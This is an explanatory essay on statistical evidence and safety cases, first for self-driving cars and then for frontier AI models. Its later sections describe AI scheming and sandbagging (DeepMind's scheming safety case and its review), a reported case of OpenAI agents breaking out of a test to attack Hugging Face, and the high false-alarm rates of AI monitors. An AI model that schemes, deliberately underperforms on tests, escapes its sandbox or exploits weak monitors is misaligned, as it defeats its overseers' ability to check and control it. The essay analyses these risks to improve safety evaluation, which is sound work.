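The track tests do not settle the question either. A real Lincoln running the Autoware driving program circled a track while the simulator surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The car received their positions by radio instead of detecting them with its own sensors, so the tests left out perception errors. Feng and colleagues also used simplified models of human drivers on the tracks to keep the number of laps manageable, and they could not check the result directly because that would have taken 25 million laps.

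The estimate of 25 million ordinary laps seems doubtful because it is so large. It implies that the car would crash about once in 830,000 laps of the 4-kilometer highway track, or once in 2 million miles, about four times as far as American drivers go between reported crashes. When Liu and colleagues later tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of the urban track, it crashed about once in 330 miles. Differences in software and roads are unlikely to explain a roughly 6,000-fold difference in crash rates. The simplified virtual drivers probably explain much of it, since they seldom put the car in danger. They would also have inflated the speed-up, because importance sampling saves the most tests when crashes in ordinary traffic are rarest.

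### Does simulated traffic match the road?

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, extend the argument about rarity from cars to drones, medical devices and household robots. They think it is impractical to prove that such a machine is safe in every situation. They would prove instead that its failure rate is below a stated limit, such as the one in a billion flight hours used for aircraft. Mathematical proof would cover the situations simple enough for it, and sampling would cover the rest. For the sampled part, they add three kinds of error to the estimate:

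$$r \le \hat r + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{traffic}} + E_{\text{behavior}}.$$

The sampling error comes from running a limited number of tests, and the traffic error comes from modeling the surroundings wrongly. The behavior error comes from any difference between how the machine acts in the test and in real use, for instance because its sensors work better in a simulator. The bound is useful only if the whole sum stays below the limit.

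Importance sampling reduces only the sampling error. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in on 1 trip in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, but the test's interval is still 20 percent.

The traffic model also has to be extremely accurate to guarantee a low crash rate. A model that gets the probabilities wrong for 1 trip in 1,000 could understate the crash rate by up to 1 in 1,000, if the car crashes on exactly those trips. Certifying a rate of 1 in 100,000 without knowing where the car fails requires a model whose errors affect fewer than about 1 trip in 100,000. Checking for errors that rare requires real records of rare events, which are scarce.

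One reply is that police record millions of crashes by human drivers, so these crashes are not scarce. Liu and colleagues found that simulated traffic modeled on ordinary driving may produce the wrong number of crashes, so they add human error. At any moment, a virtual driver may briefly fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers then adjust the probability of each kind of error, by at most a factor of two per round, and rerun the simulation until its mix of crash types is close to the mix in crash records.

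This improves on modeling only normal driving, but the adjustment is designed to match the records, so the match is not an independent test. Different combinations of errors could also produce the same mix of crashes but endanger an automated car at different rates. The records also mostly describe people driving among other people. Drivers may follow an automated car more closely or misjudge when it will brake, and so hit it from behind more often than the records predict.

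Testers can also test a doubtful assumption without running new trips. If they decide that cut-ins are twice as common as they assumed, they can double the weights on those trips and recalculate the rate. Comparisons between software versions are less sensitive to such errors. If both versions crash only after cut-ins, a wrong frequency changes both rates by the same factor and leaves their ratio correct. But the ratio can be wrong if the new version no longer crashes after cut-ins and hits fallen loads more often.

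The most direct way to test a simulator is to predict a crash rate before release and compare it with the rate on the road. Waymo compared about 70 simulated scenarios with track runs, which checks whether a staged encounter ends the same way in both, but not how often such encounters happen. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, measuring the real rate to within 30 percent with 95% confidence takes about 43 crashes, or 64 million miles. Waymo has driven four times that distance, enough to check a simulator's predicted injury-crash rate. Checking a predicted death rate to the same precision would take about 4 billion miles if the cars were as deadly as human drivers, and more if they were safer.

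The developer therefore still needs the miles, but may not have to drive them again for every new version. If a simulator has correctly predicted the injury rates of several versions, its predictions are good evidence about the next one, as long as that version fails in similar ways and drives in similar places. A new developer has no such record, and DNV advises stating the assumptions about the simulator and the operating conditions openly so that others can challenge them.

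## Arguing safety without a proven rate: SOTIF and UL 4600

A developer that cannot prove a low failure rate before release can still write a safety case, which sets out its reasons and evidence for expecting a low rate, and invite others to look for flaws in it. Test miles, scenario results and simulated crash rates all count as evidence, but the developer also has to explain why they support the conclusion.

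This approach can work, as airliners show, even though nobody can test a flight computer for a billion hours. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, engineers instead study the computer's design and construction until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. That confidence makes testing count for much more. Test results alone justify only even odds that a failure-free record will continue for as long again. If an observer was already 95 percent confident that the system had no faults, conservative Bayesian inference supports a forecast about ten times as long as the record.

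Bloomfield and Rushby add that the initial argument for a new system's safety needs to cover only its first year, when few copies are running. If those copies will run for 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of testing without failures are enough, which one copy running nonstop would complete in 14 months. A first year without failures then supports a larger fleet in the second. They call this bootstrapping, and concede that it exposes the earliest users to more risk than later ones. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher, objects to bootstrapping from test results alone but accepts it when there is good reason for the initial confidence.

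An average failure rate also leaves out factors that matter when deciding whether to release a car. When Ladkin asked the System Safety mailing list about the RAND paper, Koopman replied that there is much more to safety than failure rates, and mentioned negligent driving and the transfer of risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 10 car occupants and 2 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 3 occupants and 4 pedestrians over the same miles. Total deaths would fall from 12 to 7, but pedestrian deaths would double. A safety case can include a separate claim about pedestrians, which the car might not meet.

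### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with faults, such as a broken brake controller. But an automated car can also cause harm when every part works as intended, because the design is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), published in 2022, covers these hazards and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a system that needs supervision.

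For example, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had detected her, but its method of combining sensor results was poor. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, its radar detected the woman, who was walking with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds, the lidar (a laser sensor) classified her as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, unknown, and a bicycle again. The software kept switching between sensors and classifications, so it never determined where she was going.

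In SOTIF terms, a person pushing a bicycle across the road was a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that sets off hazardous behavior. The weakness was already in the software but did no harm until someone crossed that way. Low sun or heavy spray can trigger other weaknesses.

ISO 21448 sorts situations into four areas by whether the engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples below come from the Michigan tests of Autoware.

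| Area | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | Checks that new versions still handle it |
| Known and hazardous | A pedestrian crosses where there is no crosswalk | Improves the software, or removes the situation from the ODD |
| Unknown and hazardous | Another vehicle edges into a small roundabout at a particular position, before the testers discovered the problem | Searches for such situations |
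| Unknown and safe | Any situation nobody has thought of that the car would handle well | Nothing urgent, though testing will reveal some of these too |

Removing a situation from the operational design domain (ODD) can be as effective as fixing the software. A car that cannot drive safely in heavy rain may be safe in a taxi service that stops when it rains.

Reducing the unknown hazardous area is harder. Developers look for unknown hazards by driving on varied roads and running simulations with random variations, and each hazard they find becomes a known one. Waymo, for example, found 106 events that its scenario catalogue did not cover. But nobody can list the hazards that remain undiscovered, so a developer needs statistics to argue that they are rare.

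### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448 requires the developer to choose an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, which is the amount of testing that would show the car meets the criterion. The developer can often set the target for a behavior that is more common than the harm.

Suppose an automated car sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and the developer decides that this may injure someone at most once in 100 million miles. Most false braking hurts nobody. To injure someone, it has to happen when another car is close behind, the driver of that car has to fail to avoid a collision, and the collision has to cause an injury. If $A$ is the tolerable rate of injuries, the tolerable rate of false braking is

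$$R = \frac{A}{P_E\,P_C\,P_S},$$

where $P_E$, $P_C$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities of these three steps, each given the one before. If they are 1/10, 1/2 and 1/10, one false braking in 200 causes an injury. The car may therefore brake falsely once in 500,000 miles. By the rule of three, the validation target is 1.5 million miles without any false braking, whereas testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million miles without an injury.

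The shorter test relies on the three probabilities. If one false braking in 50 causes an injury, a car that just meets the tolerable braking rate will injure four times as many people as the criterion allows. The developer has to support the probabilities with other evidence, such as records of how closely people follow automated cars. The calculation also works only for a behavior the developer has already identified, so it does not limit the harm from unknown hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critics of SOTIF want to supplement its massive but incomplete experiments with mathematical proof, which can in principle cover every case within a defined context.

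### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. UL, an American organization that writes product-safety standards, published the first edition in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. The third edition, from March 2023, added material on heavy trucks.

UL 4600 requires the developer to present claims about the vehicle, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. A large claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe around pedestrians", rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence or on still smaller claims. The standard does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles.

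Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which are topics and known pitfalls for the safety case to address. They include perception errors, maintenance, software tools, and what happens to passengers when there is no driver to help them. The developer can omit some prompts but has to justify doing so. The prompts cannot include hazards nobody has thought of, but they make it harder to overlook the familiar ones.

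The developer also has to audit its own safety case and have an independent assessor review it. The assessor examines whether the arguments are sound, whether the evidence supports them, and whether the developer has dealt with UL 4600's prompts. A favorable assessment means that the developer has justified its claims well, but it doesn't measure the crash rate.

After release, the developer has to track safety performance indicators. Johansson and Koopman, quoted by Bloomfield and Rushby, define these as metrics, supported by data, that set a threshold on the validity of a claim in the safety case. A performance figure such as average braking distance becomes an indicator once the developer states which claim it tests and what value would show that the claim is false.

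### One claim, its evidence and its refutation

Take the claim that a car will injure a pedestrian at most once in 20 million miles within its ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby use a one-meter buffer around pedestrians as an example of a supporting claim, and the rest of the argument could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence before release | Indicator after release |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians early enough to react | Sensor recordings in which people have marked every pedestrian | Pedestrians who appear in a reviewed sample of video but not in the car's own list of objects |
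| The car comes within a meter of a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 miles | Test driving and simulation | Breaches of the buffer per 10,000 miles |
| When someone steps out suddenly, the car avoids a collision if a careful driver could | Scenario tests on a track and in simulation | Emergency stops in which the car reacted later than in the tests |

The argument is that a car that sees people, gives them room, and reacts well to surprises will rarely hit them.

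Suppose the true rate of buffer breaches is 1.5 in 10,000 miles, which is 50 percent higher than the developer claimed. Over 400,000 miles, the claim predicts 40 breaches and the true rate predicts an average of 60. If the developer rejects the claim at 52 or more breaches, it has a 4 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a car that only just meets the claim and an 86 percent chance of catching this one. A fleet as large as Waymo's drives that far in less than a day. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, so a test based on 40 expected crashes would take about 1.5 billion miles.

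If only one car breaches the buffer too often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the software or the safety case is probably wrong, and the developer should revise the case and perhaps restrict the service in the meantime.

A good result on this indicator is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a car that does not detect a pedestrian will not record a breach of the buffer. The count could stay low because the detection claim is false, so the indicator for detection needs an independent source, such as people reviewing video. The developer also has to justify the link between breaches and injuries, since a car could always keep its distance from the people it sees and still hit someone who runs out from behind a van.

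### Waymo's safety case and its crash figures

Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before release, and uses its crash comparison only as a check afterwards. Its internal process, the Safety Framework, has guidelines for approving each candidate software version. The safety case is meant to show an absence of unreasonable risk, and describes the system, the methods and metrics that Waymo uses to validate it, and the results. Waymo argues that good results in its current cities are a reason to expect the process to work in new ones.

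This division is sensible, but a favorable crash comparison is a weak test of the safety case unless the company has said in advance what it expects. Suppose a safety case predicts 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, and the cars achieve 50 percent fewer. The published comparison still looks good, but something in the safety case is wrong.

### The UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bennett Jones, the rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, and they apply to Levels 3, 4 and 5.

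According to the proposal summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on the vehicle after release. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that auditors must examine the management system, which must cover the vehicle's whole life, and that simulators and other test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The vehicle must also record safety data.

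Audits, testing and monitoring can each catch problems that the others miss. An audit can find that a company has no reliable way to act on crash reports, which no track test would reveal. Testing can show that a car is dangerous even when the company that built it is well run, and monitoring can find hazards that neither the company nor the auditors imagined.

The same rules form part of two international agreements, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (AFP, The Korea Herald). Countries in the 1958 agreement recognize one another's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in one country can sell the car in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, and they must write the rules into national law before the rules bind manufacturers there.

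Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM, the Emirates' news agency, said roughly one month after adoption, while a UN official told AFP he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the 1958 agreement because its members normally have six months to object to a new regulation. Bennett Jones expected a guidance document later in 2026 to help countries apply the rules consistently.

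### Can a convincing argument be wrong?

One objection is that a safety case can persuade its readers and still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the document as paperwork and missed the fire hazard.

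An argument that looks rigorous can also contain an error that is hard to see. Suppose a car's main software misses a hazard once in 10,000 encounters, and so does a separate backup system. If the failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million encounters. But some situations are difficult for every sensor, so the backup may be more likely to fail when the main software does. If it fails in 1 percent of those cases, both miss the hazard once in a million encounters, 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate independence, because joint failures are too rare to test for.

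The best reply is that a safety case exposes its assumptions to criticism. A reader who sees the figure of one in 100 million can ask about independence, but would have little to examine if the company published only its conclusion. Safety performance indicators test some of the assumptions after release. This reply is convincing only if critics can read the safety case and the developer has to answer them.

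Software that learns from data poses a more serious difficulty. Testing is so valuable for airliners because understanding the design already gives engineers confidence in it, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not think anyone understands learned software well enough for that. They suggest surrounding it with simple, conventional software that steps in when the learned part does something dangerous. This works for a drone that has to stay inside a fixed area, because an ordinary navigation system can check its position. But a car's backup must know where the pedestrians are, which usually also requires learned perception. A simple automatic brake would help but would not prevent every type of crash. The safety case for a self-driving car therefore needs road evidence more than an airliner's does.

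### Who checks, and against what number?

Assessors can also become too close to the company they assess, especially if it pays them and decides whether to hire them again. Haddon-Cave criticized QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, for failing to do its job properly. Public regulators are less exposed to commercial pressure, but they often depend on the manufacturer for information and expertise. Publishing safety cases is an additional safeguard, since outside reviewers do not need the company's approval. The road-reporting rules give outsiders some evidence, but not the reasoning in a company's safety case.

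The other common objection is that none of these rules sets a number for "safe enough". ISO 21448 leaves the acceptance criterion to the developer, and UL 4600 requires a justification without setting a maximum crash rate. The UN rules call for performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, but they prescribe no single performance metric, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which covers the draft. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs.

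One reply is that a fixed number would give false comfort, because no test before release could show that a car meets it. There is also no agreement on the number. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual traffic deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers.

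These are good reasons for regulators not to depend on a number alone, but they do not justify leaving the choice to each company. Two developers could follow ISO 21448 with acceptance criteria that differ by a factor of ten, and a passenger would have no way to know. Requiring companies to publish their criteria would largely solve this without forcing regulators to pick a universal figure. The FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, so there may be room to add such a requirement. (The FIA represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport.)

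### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems should use safety cases to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder than for a machine that engineers build to a specification. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and they often have to compare the model with an existing system that nobody certified as safe. If a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model after the safety case is written.

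Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two main steps:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at acting undetected, and would also need some awareness of its own situation, such as how its developers monitor it.
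- Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on tests of both abilities, so it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

A model that lacks either ability would be safe under this argument, so DeepMind does not have to show that the model's goals are good or estimate how often the model would scheme.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and being unusually explicit about its structure, but found important gaps.

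The reviewers could not tell exactly what the case covered. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so they adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A model with access to Google's search and cloud systems could do far more damage than one that a few researchers use in isolation. The reviewers also wanted the case to state what would make it invalid, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that it assumes are absent.

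The reviewers then challenged the first step. DeepMind supported it with the premise that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues replied with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own threshold. One counterexample is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind wrote it, but both cases were accidents, so a narrower premise about deliberate sabotage might survive. The reviewers found, however, that DeepMind gave little evidence for that premise.

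For the second step, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model did badly on the tests. The results only weakly support the claim that it lacks these abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

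Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 95 percent of the time, and a capable model that tries its best fails 10 percent of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from a model without the ability. But if half of the capable models would fail on purpose, capable models fail 55 percent of the time overall, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. Repeating the test would not help much, because a model that fails on purpose once would probably do it again.

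The reviewers also argued that model tests alone are not enough for such a high-stakes decision. They wanted evidence about the company's processes and organization too, as is standard in aviation and the car industry.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in a published safety case, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and saw no unpublished evidence. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Bloomfield helped develop the method the team used, so the paper's favorable view of that method is not independent.

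### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case for a car concerns its release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, applies the idea to training, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still training it. That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. They recommend, among other things:

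- checking training data and penalizing models that exploit flaws in their tasks
- attacking the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model runs) with partly trained versions of the model, to find ways out before the model does
- keeping records of the model's actions that nobody can alter afterwards
- monitoring the model live, with a system that can pause the run automatically
- tracking whether the model recognizes that it is in a test, and setting thresholds that block further progress

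The thresholds could work as safety performance indicators. If a safety case relies on a model's good behavior in tests, a model that often recognizes when it is being tested undermines that evidence, and a threshold fixed in advance forces the developer to respond. The other recommendations are mostly safeguards. They could support a claim that a training run is safe, but the developer still has to state the claim and explain why the safeguards are sufficient.

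*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. It also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal uses of frontier models that involve tools.

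OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both belong to the organization whose models they judge, so the review process OpenAI described is closer to the internal audit in UL 4600 than to its independent assessment.

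## The same arithmetic for language models

A developer writing a safety case for a language model may want to claim that some harm is rare. Kalra and Paddock's formulas are not specific to cars, so the developer can use them, with conversations in place of miles, to work out how much evidence the claim needs.

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. The table lists the number of conversations required beside RAND's figures for road deaths.

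| What the test must show | Conversations, for a harm of 1 in a million | Miles, for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures and 95% confidence | 3 million | 275 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent, with 95% confidence | 96 million | 8.8 billion |
| A rate 20 percent below the benchmark, with 95% confidence and 80 percent power | 124 million | 11 billion |

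The numbers of conversations needed are about 90 times smaller than the numbers of miles because the harm is about 90 times as common per conversation as death is per mile.

The last row assumes that the tester already knows the comparator's rate exactly, as Kalra and Paddock assumed for human drivers. For a language model the comparator is often the previous model, and the tester has to measure its failures too. Chance then affects both counts, and the number of conversations needed with each model is

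$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\lambda_{\text{old}}+\lambda_{\text{new}})}{(\lambda_{\text{old}}-\lambda_{\text{new}})^2}.$$

If the old model causes harm in 1 in a million conversations and the new model in 0.8 in a million, detecting the difference takes 278 million conversations per model. If the new model halves the rate, 37 million per model are enough.

### What a benchmark with no failures proves

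Public safety benchmarks are far smaller than this. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 harmful requests. Kaur calculates how much a tester's beliefs should change after a test produces no harmful replies.

The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model's harm rate is $p$, or it is some fraction $r$ of that. A test of $n$ prompts with no harmful reply is less likely at the higher rate, by the ratio

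$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

If $\Lambda_0$ is 0.1, the result makes the odds of the higher rate ten times lower than they were before the test. A tester who wants the odds to fall at least to a fraction $\tau$ of their old value therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p)/(1-rp)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}.$$

Kaur sets $r$ at one half because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction. A perfect score on AdvBench lowers the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 by a factor of about 14. When the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3, and when it is one in a million, the odds barely change.

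The standard of evidence $\tau$ depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds. The regulator should release the model only if the test brings the odds of the higher rate down to 1 to 100, so $\tau$ is 0.01. The table gives the number of prompts needed to meet various standards. The last column extends Kaur's figures using the same formulas.

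| What a result with no failures must do | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of this rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 | 1.4 million |
| Be less than 5 percent likely at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 | 3.0 million |
| Lower the odds 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 | 4.6 million |
| Lower the odds 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 | 9.2 million |

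Even 3 million conversations without a failure reduce the odds that a model's failure rate is one in a million, rather than one in two million, by a factor of only 4.5. A model with the lower rate would average 1.5 failures over that many conversations, so a perfect record is a little surprising for it too.

Kaur compares these requirements with eight public test sets of 250 to 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and none is large enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. Kaur says the sets fall short by three orders of magnitude for rare harms. That is about right for AdvBench at a rate of 1 in 100,000, where lowering the odds tenfold takes nearly 900 times as many prompts. The largest set falls short by the same margin at about 1 in a million.

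Showing that a new model is better than an old one is harder. A tester needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The largest test set gives a 59 percent chance of detecting that fall, and AdvBench gives a 23 percent chance.

The favorable half of Kaur's finding concerns only size. It relies on assumed harm rates and treats the prompts as independent, although benchmark writers often produce many from one template. If AdvBench consisted of families of 25 similar prompts, and replies within a family had a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts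 may resemble deliberate attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests for comparison.

Kaur claims in the summary that, for common harms, a perfect score is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is easy to misread, because both results favor the safer model. With 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would average 5.2 failures and a model at half that rate would average 2.6, so even one failure is evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges later in the paper. For rare harms, the two results point in opposite directions, and the failure is much stronger evidence. When the higher rate is 1 in 100,000 and the lower is half that, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a perfect score lowers them by about a quarter of a percent.

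A skilled attacker can produce strong evidence from far fewer trials. Suppose an expert team would get a harmful reply from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. One failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 benchmark prompts would for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But the team has to know both percentages. If its methods also work on 85 percent of safe models, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5. Kaur also counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many messages the attackers send, because each message depends on the replies before it. These trials test whether an expert can get the harmful reply, so they do not replace an estimate of how often ordinary users will receive it.

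Few developers publish enough for these calculations. In nine reports on major models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful replies and an exact number of trials, and none with information on how far the trials depended on one another.

### Exposure in a day instead of centuries

Kaur assumes that a benchmark can feasibly contain at most 100,000 independent trials. Under this limit, a perfect score cannot halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1 in 72,000, and Kaur recommends that developers rely on other evidence for harms that rare. The limit is reasonable for a list of prompts that people write and check, but far too low for a model in public use.

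Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and it has since announced more than 1 billion active users, according to CTV News. If 900 million people each have one conversation a week, ChatGPT completes 3 million conversations in about 34 minutes and 124 million in 23 hours. RAND's hypothetical fleet would need 500 years to complete the equivalent test for deaths. Waymo, at its current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, would need more than 50 years.

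Failures in ordinary use may not be independent, for example because one trick for getting past a model's safeguards spreads among users. If failures come in batches of ten, the test needs ten times as many conversations, which is 1.24 billion, or about ten days of use.

A developer could also generate this much exposure before release. OpenAI says its programming interface, which other companies use to access its models, processes more than 15 billion tokens (word fragments) per minute. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, 124 million conversations come to 248 billion tokens, or about 17 minutes of that traffic. The developer would still need realistic test conversations, which Williams and colleagues propose taking from an earlier model's records.

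Large-scale use also exposes many people to rare harms. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that events developers never saw before release are likely to become prominent afterwards. If one conversation in a million were harmful, 900 million weekly conversations would include 900 harmful ones, and a test on 124 million real conversations would include about 100. A society might accept that many offensive remarks, but not that many usable instructions for making a weapon, so evidence gathered after release can't justify the release when each failure is catastrophic. Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests requires other methods.

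### Finding the failures

The calculations so far assume that the developer notices every failure. People cannot read 124 million conversations, so developers use graders, which are usually language models that read each conversation and flag harmful ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful ones that the grader catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate on harmless ones. Then

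$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{cases found}} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{s\,\pi}.$$

Suppose a grader catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. If one conversation in a million is harmful, the grader raises about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches.

Psychologists call ignoring this the base-rate fallacy, and several recent papers measure its effect on AI monitors. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether another model had hidden intentions, and found that most of their alarms were false when the behavior was rare. GPT-4.1's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, had already fallen sharply at 5 percent prevalence.

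Actual graders are much worse than the imaginary one:

- *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on 5,000 responses, of which 146 were harmful. The grader caught 70 of these, missed 76 and raised 233 false alarms.
- *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that look for agents under an attacker's control. One of them, set to catch 80 percent of attacks, raised 12.2 false alarms per true one when 2 percent of runs were attacks.
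- *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict misconduct before it happens. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25 percent of cases and at least 70 percent of its alarms are correct when 8 percent of the cases are unethical.

The next table applies the false-alarm rates that these results imply to a harm of one in a million.

| Grader | False-alarm rate | Share of cases caught | False alarms per case found in the original test | At one in a million |
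|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary grader | 0.1% | 100% | | 1,000 |
| Monitor that just meets the standard in *PreAct-Bench* | 2.8% | 75% | 0.4 | 37,000 |
| Grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 4.8% | 48% | 3.3 | 100,000 |
| Detector of hijacked agents | about 20% | about 80% | 12.2 | 250,000 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because these tests contain many difficult cases, while ordinary conversations are often about recipes or homework. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 39 percent of the harmless runs that most resembled attacks, but only 12 percent of ordinary ones. Using the lower rate still reduces its false alarms by less than half, however. In the same paper's main comparison, only a simple detector based on word frequencies had precision above 50 percent at 2 percent prevalence.

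People can check the flagged conversations, and for the imaginary grader this is practical. The 124 million conversations would produce about 124,000 flags, which would take about 10,000 hours to review at five minutes each, or a year's work for five people. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the false alarms, they would add 1,240 false cases to the roughly 100 true ones. The developer would then need another round of review by people who do not make the same mistakes.

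Comparing the number of flags without reviewing them would work much worse. The grader would flag about 1,001 conversations per million for the old model and 1,000.8 for one that is 20 percent safer. Detecting this difference with 80 percent power would take about 155 billion conversations, or more than three years of use by 900 million people having one conversation a week each. The false-alarm rate would also have to stay almost perfectly constant, since a fall from 0.1 to 0.09998 percent would reduce flags by the same amount as the improvement.

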